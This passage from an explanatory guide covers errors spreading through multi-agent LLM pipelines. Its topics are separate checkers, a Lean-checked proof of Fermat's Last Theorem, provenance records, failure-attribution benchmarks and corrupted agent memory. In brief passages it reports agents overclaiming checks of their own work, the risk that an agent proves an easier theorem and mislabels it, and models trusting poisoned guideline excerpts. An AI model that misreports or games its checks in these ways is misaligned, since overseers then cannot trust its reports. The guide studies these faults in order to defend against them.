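| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 49.3% | 17.4 points |
| Qwen-Plus | Alibaba | 56.0% | 31.5 points |
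| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 57.3% | 28.3 points |

The two OpenAI models did about as well as others of similar ability. Accuracy on the full set of tasks explained 77% of the variation in the gains, so ability seems to have mattered more than the developer. On MuSiQue, models from other developers did 27.4 points better than the two from OpenAI, but they were also far better at those questions alone.

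These models answered the tasks without seeing the draft, so the experiment does not show whether a reviewer is too lenient towards work by a related model. Choosing a reviewer from another developer does not guarantee that it will make different mistakes. In Kohli's study, nine judges from seven model families made many of the same mistakes.

Mishra's pipeline can call a second checker that is separated from the main agent in other ways as well. It receives only the original question and the disputed claim, without the main agent's reasoning, and searches its own fixed copy of Wikipedia. Mishra reports that it resolved 95.2% of the cases sent to it, using twice the compute. It handled only cases that both the document check and the drift check had flagged, which may have been the clearest ones. The two models came from the same family (GPT-4o for the main agent and GPT-4o mini for the checker),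 and no comparison shows how much each form of separation contributed.

Hiding the reasoning from the checker is still a sensible precaution, because downstream models in Gong and colleagues' experiments often adopted a wrong draft even though they had the evidence. A checker has no draft to follow if it works out its own answer from the source and software then compares that answer with the draft.

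### Proof as a checkpoint

Mathematics has the strictest check available. A formal proof is written entirely in a language that a computer can check. Software such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier results by the rules of logic, regardless of how confident it sounds or how well known its author is.

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and people needed months to verify it.

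Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the original team had dozens of agents and that 1,000 agents later reproduced the result. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the newer models formalised the proof in 30 hours.

Without a check on each step, a project of this size would almost certainly contain errors. If each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. With Lean, the agents lose time on a faulty proof, but no later result can depend on it unnoticed.

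The agents shared their work through a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build it, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform also tracks dependencies between theorems. Because software has checked the proof of an earlier theorem, an agent can use that theorem without trusting the agent that proved it, which removes the usual danger of an inherited claim.

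Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. An agent could prove an easier theorem and label it Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A proof could also rest on an extra assumption or a placeholder for a missing step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof has no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

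These final checks are manageable because only one statement has to match the original question. A badly worded intermediate theorem might be useless, but it cannot make the final theorem false, since Lean also checks every use of it. In a financial report, by contrast, readers may act on any sentence, so every sentence has to be right.

The agents also had a known route to follow, because their plan stayed close to Wiles's proof. The mathematician funded to formalise the theorem says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

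Few other fields have claims that can be stated so exactly or checked so quickly. In production engineering, the consequences of a change may appear long after an agent makes it, and Beckett adds that the field has no standard format for publishing such work. Software tests come closer, but each test covers only the cases its author chose.

A pipeline can still put some of its claims in a form that software can check. If the analyst gives each growth rate as a formula with references to both years' figures, a program can look up the figures and repeat the calculation. The writer's remark about supply chains can't be put in that form, so a model or a person has to judge it against the filing.

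## Recording where each claim came from

To repeat the analyst's calculation, software needs a record of which figures the analyst used and where they came from. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from, how an agent or person derived it, and whether anyone checked it.

Drug allergy entries in medical records show what happens when the basis for a claim isn't recorded. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan et al., 2025) reviews studies in which 30–50% of allergy entries lacked the details needed to judge the patient's risk. An entry may name a drug but not the reaction, which could have been anything from a life-threatening allergy to diarrhoea. Most record systems make these details optional, so staff often leave them out. More than 95% of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy can take penicillin safely, but a doctor can't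 identify them from an entry that names only the drug.

### What to record

This is a possible record for the wrong figure in the Boeing example, with invented details about the document.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C1: Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion |
| Source | Annual report, first version, page 54 |
| Exact passage | The cost row of the table, copied by software |
| Asserted by | Researcher agent, with its model version and run number |
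| Basis | Read from a document (other options: calculated, guessed) |
| Dates | The year the figure covers, and the day the agent read it |
| Stated uncertainty | None |
| Check | None |

The exact passage is the most useful part of the record. If the researcher reports $71.2 billion but the quoted row contains $63.1 billion, software can flag the mismatch before the analyst starts. If the researcher took $71.2 billion from the wrong row, the numbers will match, but a reader can still spot the error from the row's heading. With only a page number, every later reader would have to search the page again.

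The entry for a check should include the method and the result, not just the word "checked", because someone may have misread the result, as happened with many of the COPD breathing tests. Agents should not fill in this entry for their own work, because they sometimes overclaim, as the file-review study described earlier found. The software that runs the check can record it more reliably.

The next table follows the figure through two handoffs, from the researcher to the analyst and then to the writer.

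| Step | Bare text | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion. | C1: read from the filing, unchecked |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% over the previous year. | C2: calculated from C1 and the previous year's cost; software confirmed the arithmetic |
| Writer | Boeing faces rising costs because of supply-chain disruption. | C3: costs are rising, based on C2. C4: supply-chain disruption is the cause, a guess with no source |

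The record splits the writer's sentence, which reads like a single finding, into two claims. The claim about costs depends on an unchecked figure, and the claim about their cause is the writer's guess.

A calculated claim should never have a better status than its inputs. The arithmetic behind C2 is correct, but C2 stays unchecked until someone checks C1. Otherwise, a growth rate calculated from a wrong cost could be marked "checked" just because the division was correct.

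### Existing formats

Builders do not have to invent a format for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance from the organisation that sets web standards, has three basic types. *Entities* are things such as documents and figures, *activities* are processes such as calculations, and *agents* are the people, organisations or programs responsible for them. In its notation, the analyst's step looks like this:

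```
used(calculation, C1)
wasGeneratedBy(C2, calculation)
wasDerivedFrom(C2, C1)
wasAttributedTo(C2, analyst)
```

The calculation used C1 and produced C2, C2 derives from C1, and the analyst is responsible for C2.

The first and third lines record different relations, because PROV distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. A painter may mix a colour and never apply it, in which case the finished painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, with language models, a log can show that the researcher opened the filing before writing $71.2 billion, but not that the number came from the filing. PROV does not define when one thing counts as derived from another, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

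PROV can also mark quotations, revisions and primary sources, and identify who wrote the provenance record. It has no standard field for whether anyone has verified a claim, so a builder would have to add one or record the check as a separate activity.

Medical records do have such a field. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, gives each diagnosis a *verification status*. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, defines six values for it in *ConditionVerificationStatus*.

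| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | There is not enough evidence to say the patient has the condition |
| Provisional | A tentative diagnosis, still under consideration |
| Differential | One of several possible diagnoses, used to guide tests and early treatment |
| Confirmed | There is enough evidence to say the patient has the condition |
| Refuted | Later evidence has ruled the condition out |
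| Entered in error | The entry was a mistake and is not valid |

With these values, the hospital that discharged the young woman with the weak leg could have listed both plexopathy and functional neurological disorder as "differential". The rehabilitation unit would then have seen both explanations without contacting the specialists.

HL7's *Resource Condition* defines the full record for a diagnosis, including a separate field for whether the condition is active, in remission or resolved. The record can therefore list asthma that has gone away as "confirmed" and "in remission", and asthma that the patient never had as "refuted". Agent pipelines also need to distinguish claims that have become outdated from claims that were always wrong.

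The current version of FHIR requires a condition record to include whether the condition is active, but the verification status is optional. A valid record can therefore list active COPD without indicating whether anyone confirmed it. Experience with allergy details suggests that staff will often leave an optional field empty. HL7's draft of the next version keeps the same six values for verification status and still does not require one.

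Another part of that draft, HL7's *Resource Provenance*, adapts PROV to health data. It can record whether a new entry quotes an earlier one, revises it or uses it as a source. Some hospital systems also log whether each character in a note was typed, copied or inserted by a template, and Rule and colleagues relied on such a log. This kind of log would help less with a model's output, because a model generates every character even when it only rewords its source.

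### Diagnosis, lucky guess and hearsay

Hogan and Ceusters (2016), in *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, explain why a record needs to show how someone reached a conclusion. In their example, a fictional Mr Jones has type 2 diabetes. One doctor examines him, runs tests and diagnoses it correctly. Another doctor, without access to his earlier records, examines him and misdiagnoses him with type 1 diabetes. A fortune-teller reads his horoscope and says he has type 2 diabetes, which is true but only a lucky guess. Someone who copies the first doctor's diagnosis into a letter is passing on hearsay.

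Provenance lets a reader distinguish the first doctor's diagnosis from the fortune-teller's guess, but not from the misdiagnosis, because both doctors examined the patient and reasoned from what they found. A complete record of how an agent reached a claim does not show that the claim is true, but the next reader can use it to see what kind of support to look for.

Hogan and Ceusters treat a copied diagnosis as the same claim in another place. If copies keep the original claim's identifier, a reader can tell whether three matching notes come from three examinations or from one examination and two copies. In the earlier illustration, the diagnosis had a 96% chance of being right in the first case and a 75% chance in the second. A doctor who reads an existing diagnosis and then examines the patient makes a new diagnosis, but not a fully independent one, so the new diagnosis's record should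 list the old one as an input.

Hogan and Ceusters also count a program as making a diagnosis when it works from a patient's symptoms and test results, even though no person did the reasoning. By that standard, a summarising agent that repeats "COPD" from an old note has not made a diagnosis.

### Handoffs with a record of each answer

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested pipelines that record what each agent contributes. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic saw both and gave the final answer. Barrak compared each saved answer with the correct one to find where mistakes began. The tests used 673 questions and eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, all now old.

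In the simple pipelines used for comparison, each agent received only the question and the previous answer, and replied with one letter. Averaged over the eight combinations, the structured version raised accuracy from 79.9% to 97.2% on programming questions, from 84.7% to 89.2% on exam questions and from 79.1% to 80.7% on logic questions.

On programming questions, most of the gain that Barrak credits to structured handoffs seems to have come before any handoff. Claude answered 53.5% of the questions correctly alone and 96.1% as the planner, though it had only the question to work from both times. Different instructions or a different answer format probably explain that jump. With Claude in all three roles, the pipeline reached 97.6%, so the two handoffs added little. The results are therefore weak evidence that keeping records makes agents more accurate.

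The records are more informative about where errors began. The table shows how often each model's first answer was wrong when that model was the planner.

| Planner | Programming | Exams | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.9% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 28.6% |

GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers to exam questions, but only about 84 of the final answers in those pipelines were wrong.

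Barrak writes that the vast majority of unrepaired failures began with the planner but doesn't give a percentage. Readers can calculate one for the exam questions, because the published rates at which agents repaired or spoiled answers match those runs exactly.

| Stage | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 of 2,104 |
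| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 |

At least 198 of the 228 final failures (87%) began with the planner, since at most 30 could have begun with the executor or critic. The executor and critic each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received, even though both had the full question and could answer it from scratch.

### Whether models use provenance

A record helps the next agent only if it affects what that agent does. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 fictional patient cases. For each case, a model had to choose the more trustworthy of two versions of a medical guideline excerpt, one authentic and one altered. The models had no search tools, so they could judge only the text itself.

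The models chose the authentic version 59.4% of the time, not much better than chance. The order of the two versions affected their choices more than the content did. Accuracy was 82.3% when the authentic version came first and 36.7% when it came second. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two versions as equivalent, even though one might lack a safety warning.

One kind of provenance did affect the models' choices. They chose the altered version only about 12% of the time when it was marked as archived, but about 39% of the time when the alteration was a made-up journal reference. Some explanations described the false reference as additional evidence. These rates are approximate because the paper's counts for the different alterations add up to more than the total number of tests.

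Gong and colleagues found that labelling a draft as the output of "an unverified tool" did not reduce copying, which seems to conflict with the success of the archived mark. The tasks may explain the difference. Omar and colleagues asked models which of two sources to trust, and "archived" was a clear reason to choose the other one. Gong and colleagues asked models to answer a question, and the label gave no reason to think that this particular draft was wrong. No experiment has tested the same label in both tasks.

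A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a check. In the guideline test, average confidence was 0.75 for right choices and 0.65 for wrong ones, and only two models were significantly more confident when they were right. A provenance record should keep the source's words of doubt, such as "suspected", separate from the model's own confidence score.

### Making software act on a label

Models respond unevenly to labels, so it is safer to have ordinary software act on the labels. In the Boeing pipeline, software could let the writer use an unchecked figure in a draft but block publication of the report until the figure passes a check. This would work even if the "unchecked" label had little or no effect on the model's output.

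FHIR similarly treats the verification status as a *modifier*, a field that changes the meaning of the rest of the record. A 2015 draft by HL7 required any software that processes a record to take account of its modifiers, and required the readable summary to include them. For example, a program that counts COPD patients could not ignore the word "refuted", and a summary could not drop the word "provisional" from a diagnosis.

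Warnings are weaker because people can dismiss them. According to Molloy and colleagues, clinicians override more than 80% of drug-allergy alerts, including over 70% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions. With so many false allergy labels in the records, clinicians have learned to expect false alarms. A well-timed alert can still help. One team added a reminder 24 hours after an allergy test if nobody had changed the patient's entry, and the share of entries updated or removed rose from 51% to 67%.

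A builder can stop agents from taking irreversible actions based on unchecked claims, but let them use those claims in work that someone will review. Blocking every unchecked claim would stop most pipelines from running.

### Costs and false citations

Full records make an agent's input much longer. Suppose a claim takes 15 tokens (the units of text a model reads) by itself and 150 with its record. Including the records for 200 claims would then add 27,000 tokens to the input of every step that receives them. A pipeline can avoid most of this increase by keeping the full records in a database and passing along only each claim's identifier, source and status.

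Every stored document and claim also needs a unique identifier and a version. If a record cites "the annual report" and the company later issues a corrected one, the reference may lead to a different number. HL7 warns that systems without identifiers and versions may have to add them to support provenance.

Barrak reports that the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and could take 20 to 25 seconds, compared with about two seconds in the lightest setups. Running three models instead of one probably accounts for most of the difference. For people, the main burden is filling in the fields. One hospital team added a section to its note template that asked clinicians to verify each allergy, and had pharmacists complete missing details. After a year, 45% of entries were complete, up from 20%.

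A complete record can also be wrong, because a model may cite a document that doesn't exist or a real page that doesn't support the claim. Software can catch the cruder errors by opening the source, searching for the quoted passage and confirming that it contains the number in the claim. These checks would have exposed the made-up references in the guideline test, but they would not catch a genuine quotation that fails to support the claim. If Boeing's filing mentions supply-chain delays on one page and higher costs on another, the writer could quote both accurately and still have no evidence that the delays caused the costs.

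## Tracing a wrong output and correcting every copy

Some wrong claims get past every check, and people notice them only after other documents have repeated them. Correcting only the document where someone found the mistake leaves the other copies in place. False reports of penicillin allergy are a well-measured example of claims that can return after someone has corrected them.

### Why removed allergy labels come back

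Between 5% and 15% of hospital patients report a penicillin allergy, but more than 90% of them do not have one, according to *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* (Nürnberg, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025). Because of the label, doctors choose other antibiotics, which are often less effective and cause more side effects. Many hospitals therefore try to remove false labels by reviewing the patient's history, doing a skin test or giving a supervised dose. In the 42 studies that Nürnberg and colleagues reviewed, hospitals removed the labels of 5,017 of 6,269 patients (80%).

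Estimates of how many removed penicillin allergy labels return vary widely. Olans, Witt and colleagues (2025), in *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history*, put the share at 36–49% of hospital patients within a year, but they took that range from a 2023 commentary and not from the studies that counted the patients. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, describes a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues with a lower figure. In that study, labels wrongly returned within twelve months for 15 of 88 patients (17%), despite an integrated electronic record. Follow-up was incomplete for another 29 patients who had lost their labels, so the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 38%.

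*Rising to the Challenge* (Arasaratnam, Guastadisegni and colleagues, 2024) found only one wrongly restored label among 53 patients at a veterans' hospital in Dallas, and staff corrected it. However, some of these patients had their labels removed just three months before the final check, and with so few patients, the true rate could be as high as 10%. Besides deleting the entry, staff explained the result to patients, gave them a card recording it and alerted their regular care team. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much these steps helped.

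Some removed labels should return. In *PEN-DEL*, a project with older hospital patients, staff removed labels from 24 people, one of whom developed an itchy rash about a week later. The team restored that patient's label and added a description of the reaction. A count of returned labels therefore overstates the problem unless it excludes cases like this one.

False labels return partly because copies survive in other records. Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*, studied 138 patients whose penicillin allergy label had been removed from their hospital records but remained in their family doctor's records. According to Xanthos, there were documented requests to amend 94 of the family doctors' records, but only 42 were updated. Any record that wasn't updated could bring the label back in the next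 referral letter.

Patients can also keep believing an incorrect allergy record. In another trial, 23 of 351 people (6.6%) still considered themselves allergic six months after testing, though some may have been right, since some participants reported new reactions. Olans and colleagues add that patients can re-enter the allergy through online portals, and that record software can restore the alert automatically.

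Deleting a wrong label also leaves no record that it was wrong. An empty allergy field looks the same whether the patient passed a test or nobody ever asked. Olans and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic code, readable by other hospitals' systems, for patients who have proved able to take penicillin. Similarly, when a program deletes an item from a distributed database, the database keeps a marker called a tombstone. Without it, an outdated copy on another server could look like new data and restore the item.

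Even a lasting correction matters only if it changes what people do. Xanthos describes two randomised trials that measured whether it did. In PROPEL, staff training and new record tools slightly increased the share of patients who left hospital without the label, from 3.0% to 4.4%, with no clear effect on penicillin use. A difference this small could hardly have changed prescribing much. In ALABAMA, patients received an allergy assessment, support in acting on the result and an updated record. Doctors prescribed a recommended penicillin to 18% of them, compared with 3% of patients who received usual care.

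### Correcting everything built on a claim

A pipeline that has released a wrong claim can correct it in four steps:

1. Find the first step that went wrong.
2. List every claim that depends on its output.
3. Withdraw those claims and rerun the steps that produced them.
4. Record the correction, so that no agent takes up the old claim again.

The second step is easy if the provenance record lists each claim's inputs. The Boeing report contains claims C1 to C4 from the earlier example. C5 is the previous year's cost, with a value invented to fit the 8.3% rise.

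| Claim | Depends on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| C1: this year's cost was $71.2 billion | The filing | Replace with $63.1 billion |
| C5: last year's cost was $65.75 billion | The filing | Keep |
| C2: costs rose 8.3% | C1 and C5 | Recalculate: costs fell 4.0% |
| C3: costs are rising | C2 | Withdraw |
| C4: supply-chain disruption is the cause | C3 | Withdraw |

One wrong number has reversed the report's conclusion. Searching the report for "71.2" would not find C2, C3 or C4, because none of them contains that figure. C4 is especially easy to miss because the writer guessed it without a source, so a record that lists only sources would not connect it to C1. But C4 explains why costs are rising, which assumes that they are, and the record should list that assumption as an input.

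The reruns have to happen in order because the writer needs the new C2 before it can rewrite C3. They can also stop early. If the correction to C1 had been too small to change the rounded 8.3%, C3 and C4 could have stayed as they were. Leaving unaffected parts alone saves money and avoids new errors, since a language model may write something different each time it runs.

A withdrawn claim may still be true. If C3 had also rested on a statement by Boeing's management, it would have lost one of its two supports, and someone would need to judge whether the other was enough. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system* that handled such cases by storing the reasons for each belief. When a reason failed, the program dropped only the beliefs that had no other valid support.

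### How well models find the first wrong step

Without a record of inputs, someone has to work out from the log where the error began. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, experts marked the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The two usual scores, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), are *step accuracy*, which counts only the exact step, and *agent accuracy*, which also gives credit for naming the right agent at the wrong step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best automated scores were 14.2% for the step and 53.5% for the agent.

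Newer methods trace how later steps used earlier ones. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai et al., 2026) uses one agent to turn the log into a map of what each step inherited. Another agent starts from a suspect step and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier step only if the log confirms that the error came from there. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) also maps the dependencies, then has a model compare the candidate steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) uses a small model's internal signals to score each step, and raises a step's score if suspicious later steps drew on it.

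The table shows step accuracy on Who&When, with separate columns for teams that software assembled and teams that people designed.

| Method | Assembled by software | Designed by people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reads the plain log | 46.4% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% | 29.3% | 47.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 52.7% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |

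The benchmark's names for the two groups, "algorithm-generated" and "hand-crafted", describe how the teams were built. The failures in both groups arose naturally. The combined figures for the first two methods come from adding up their separate results. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested only half the runs, so their 34.5% is about ten of 29 runs.

Even the best of these methods identifies the wrong step about half the time. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers for the software-assembled teams fell within three steps of the right one, but those runs average only about nine steps, so a seven-step window covers most of a run. Better logs help weaker models most. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised DeepSeek-V3.2's step accuracy from 19.8% to 45.2%.

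An example from Deng and colleagues shows why the dependencies matter. Agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. Step 12 retrieved a correct table, but step 16 left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, so step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The error began at step 16, where an agent misused correct information.

Later steps often look worse than the original mistake. In a run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an early wrong click opened an irrelevant page, and the agent then tried and failed several times to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify one of those attempts as the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured the effect in Magentic-One, a team of agents under a central coordinator. Attribution found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle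 third and 8% of those in the first, so the errors with the most time to spread were the hardest to trace.

Tracing again looks more accurate on planted errors than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple text-based method that found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in another collection. The natural runs were also longer, averaging 27 steps against six, which must explain some of the gap. The planted errors came from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted an error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The faulty step is therefore known for certain, but the errors may not be typical of natural ones.

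*AgentHallu*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can find the step that led to a plausible but false answer. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to trace, with the five proprietary models averaging 11.6%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The benchmark was also harder than ordinary work because it left out every run on which four model judges agreed. The human annotators initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

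Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures by simulated customer-service agents. Only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent stopped too early, and the label marked the point where it stopped. On the data they tested, choosing the last step every time, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. An attribution score therefore means little unless it beats a guess based on position.

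A rerun can test a suspected cause. In *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), agents correct the suspect step, continue from there and confirm the cause only if the final answer changes from wrong to right. It also helps to rerun the uncorrected version a few times, since an agent may succeed by chance on a second attempt. The test can miss a real error if another error in the run would still make the answer wrong.

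### Estimating which agents to check first

When nobody knows which output is wrong, a risk estimate can help a reviewer decide where to look. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, present IE-Prop, which estimates each agent's chance of error from a finished run. It starts with signs of uncertainty in the agent's own output, then adjusts for the messages the agent received and how it responded. For one message, the calculation is

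risk score = own evidence + (1 − *r*) × effect if the sender was right + *r* × effect if the sender was wrong

where *r* is the sender's estimated chance of error. The score is on the log-odds scale, which a standard formula converts to a probability. Suppose the analyst's own output gives a score of −1, or a 27% risk. The researcher has a 60% chance of being wrong. The effects are −0.5 if the researcher was right and +1.5 if not. The analyst's score becomes −1 − 0.2 + 0.9 = −0.3, or a 43% risk. The writer's estimate then uses that 43%, so risk can pass along the chain. An effect can also be negative when the sender was wrong, which allows for an agent that noticed the mistake and corrected it.

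Ganguly and colleagues measured how well the risk estimates separated wrong final answers from right ones using AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer receives a higher risk than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Adding the upstream messages raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using only the final agent's own text and uncertainty. The gain was about 0.02 in chains and 0.07 where every agent saw all the earlier outputs. In chains, carrying risk through several steps, instead of using only the previous agent's own evidence, raised AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

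At that level, the estimate can help prioritize outputs for review, but it is too weak for deciding which ones to trust. The tests used only small Qwen3 models in teams of four. The method also has to learn from runs in which someone has already marked each agent's answer right or wrong.

### Errors in an agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory can reintroduce an error after the report has been corrected. Suppose the researcher agent saved the $71.2 billion figure to memory before anyone noticed the mistake. Correcting the report does not change that entry, and another agent may retrieve it weeks later. Someone tracing the error through the second agent's log would get only as far as the moment it read the entry. They could trace it further back only if the entry included the original claim's identifier and the number of the run that saved it.

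Agents may also save conclusions without the figures behind them. A search for the wrong number would miss a note such as "Boeing's costs are rising quickly." If the note lists C3 as its source, software can withdraw it along with C3.

Deleting the entry is risky because it leaves no record of the error, so an agent that later reads an old copy of the report could save the wrong figure again. It is safer to keep the claim's identifier, mark the claim "refuted" and add the date, the correct value and the passage in the filing that supports it. Software can then block the old figure whenever an agent tries to save or retrieve it. The software should give agents only the correct value, since they often follow a wrong statement even when they have the evidence against it.

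The block should not be permanent, as the patient with the delayed rash shows. If Boeing restated its accounts, a figure that was once wrong could become right. A sensible rule is to accept an old claim again only if it comes with evidence that was not considered in the correction, such as a new filing rather than another copy of the same report.

An agent can also check a memory against its source just before acting on it. This helps with errors that nobody has found yet, but it can add a lot of overhead, as the test described earlier showed.

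### Actions that a rerun cannot undo

Rerunning a step can replace the text it produced, but can't undo an action such as sending an email. It may also do further harm by sending a second message or making the same payment twice. A correction should therefore rerun the steps that produce claims and block the steps that act on the outside world. Someone can then review each past action that relied on a withdrawn claim.

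Correcting every copy of a wrong output requires a log of which claims each action used. If the pipeline emailed the 8.3% rise to 40 customers, the log should list those customers and the version they received. The remedy is a new action, such as a message that names the wrong figure and gives the right one. Database engineers call this a *compensating transaction*. A refund can cancel a mistaken charge almost completely, but a corrected email does little for a customer who has already sold shares because of the first one.

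How often a failure leaves such damage depends on the type of work. In simulations by Naagarajan and Streif, an action made the goal unreachable in nearly 40% of the airline failures but only about 2% of the retail ones. They tested whether the standard sequence of correct actions could still produce the right result, so a more inventive repair might have saved some of these cases. In most of the retail failures, the agent had left the task unfinished, and someone could still have completed it.
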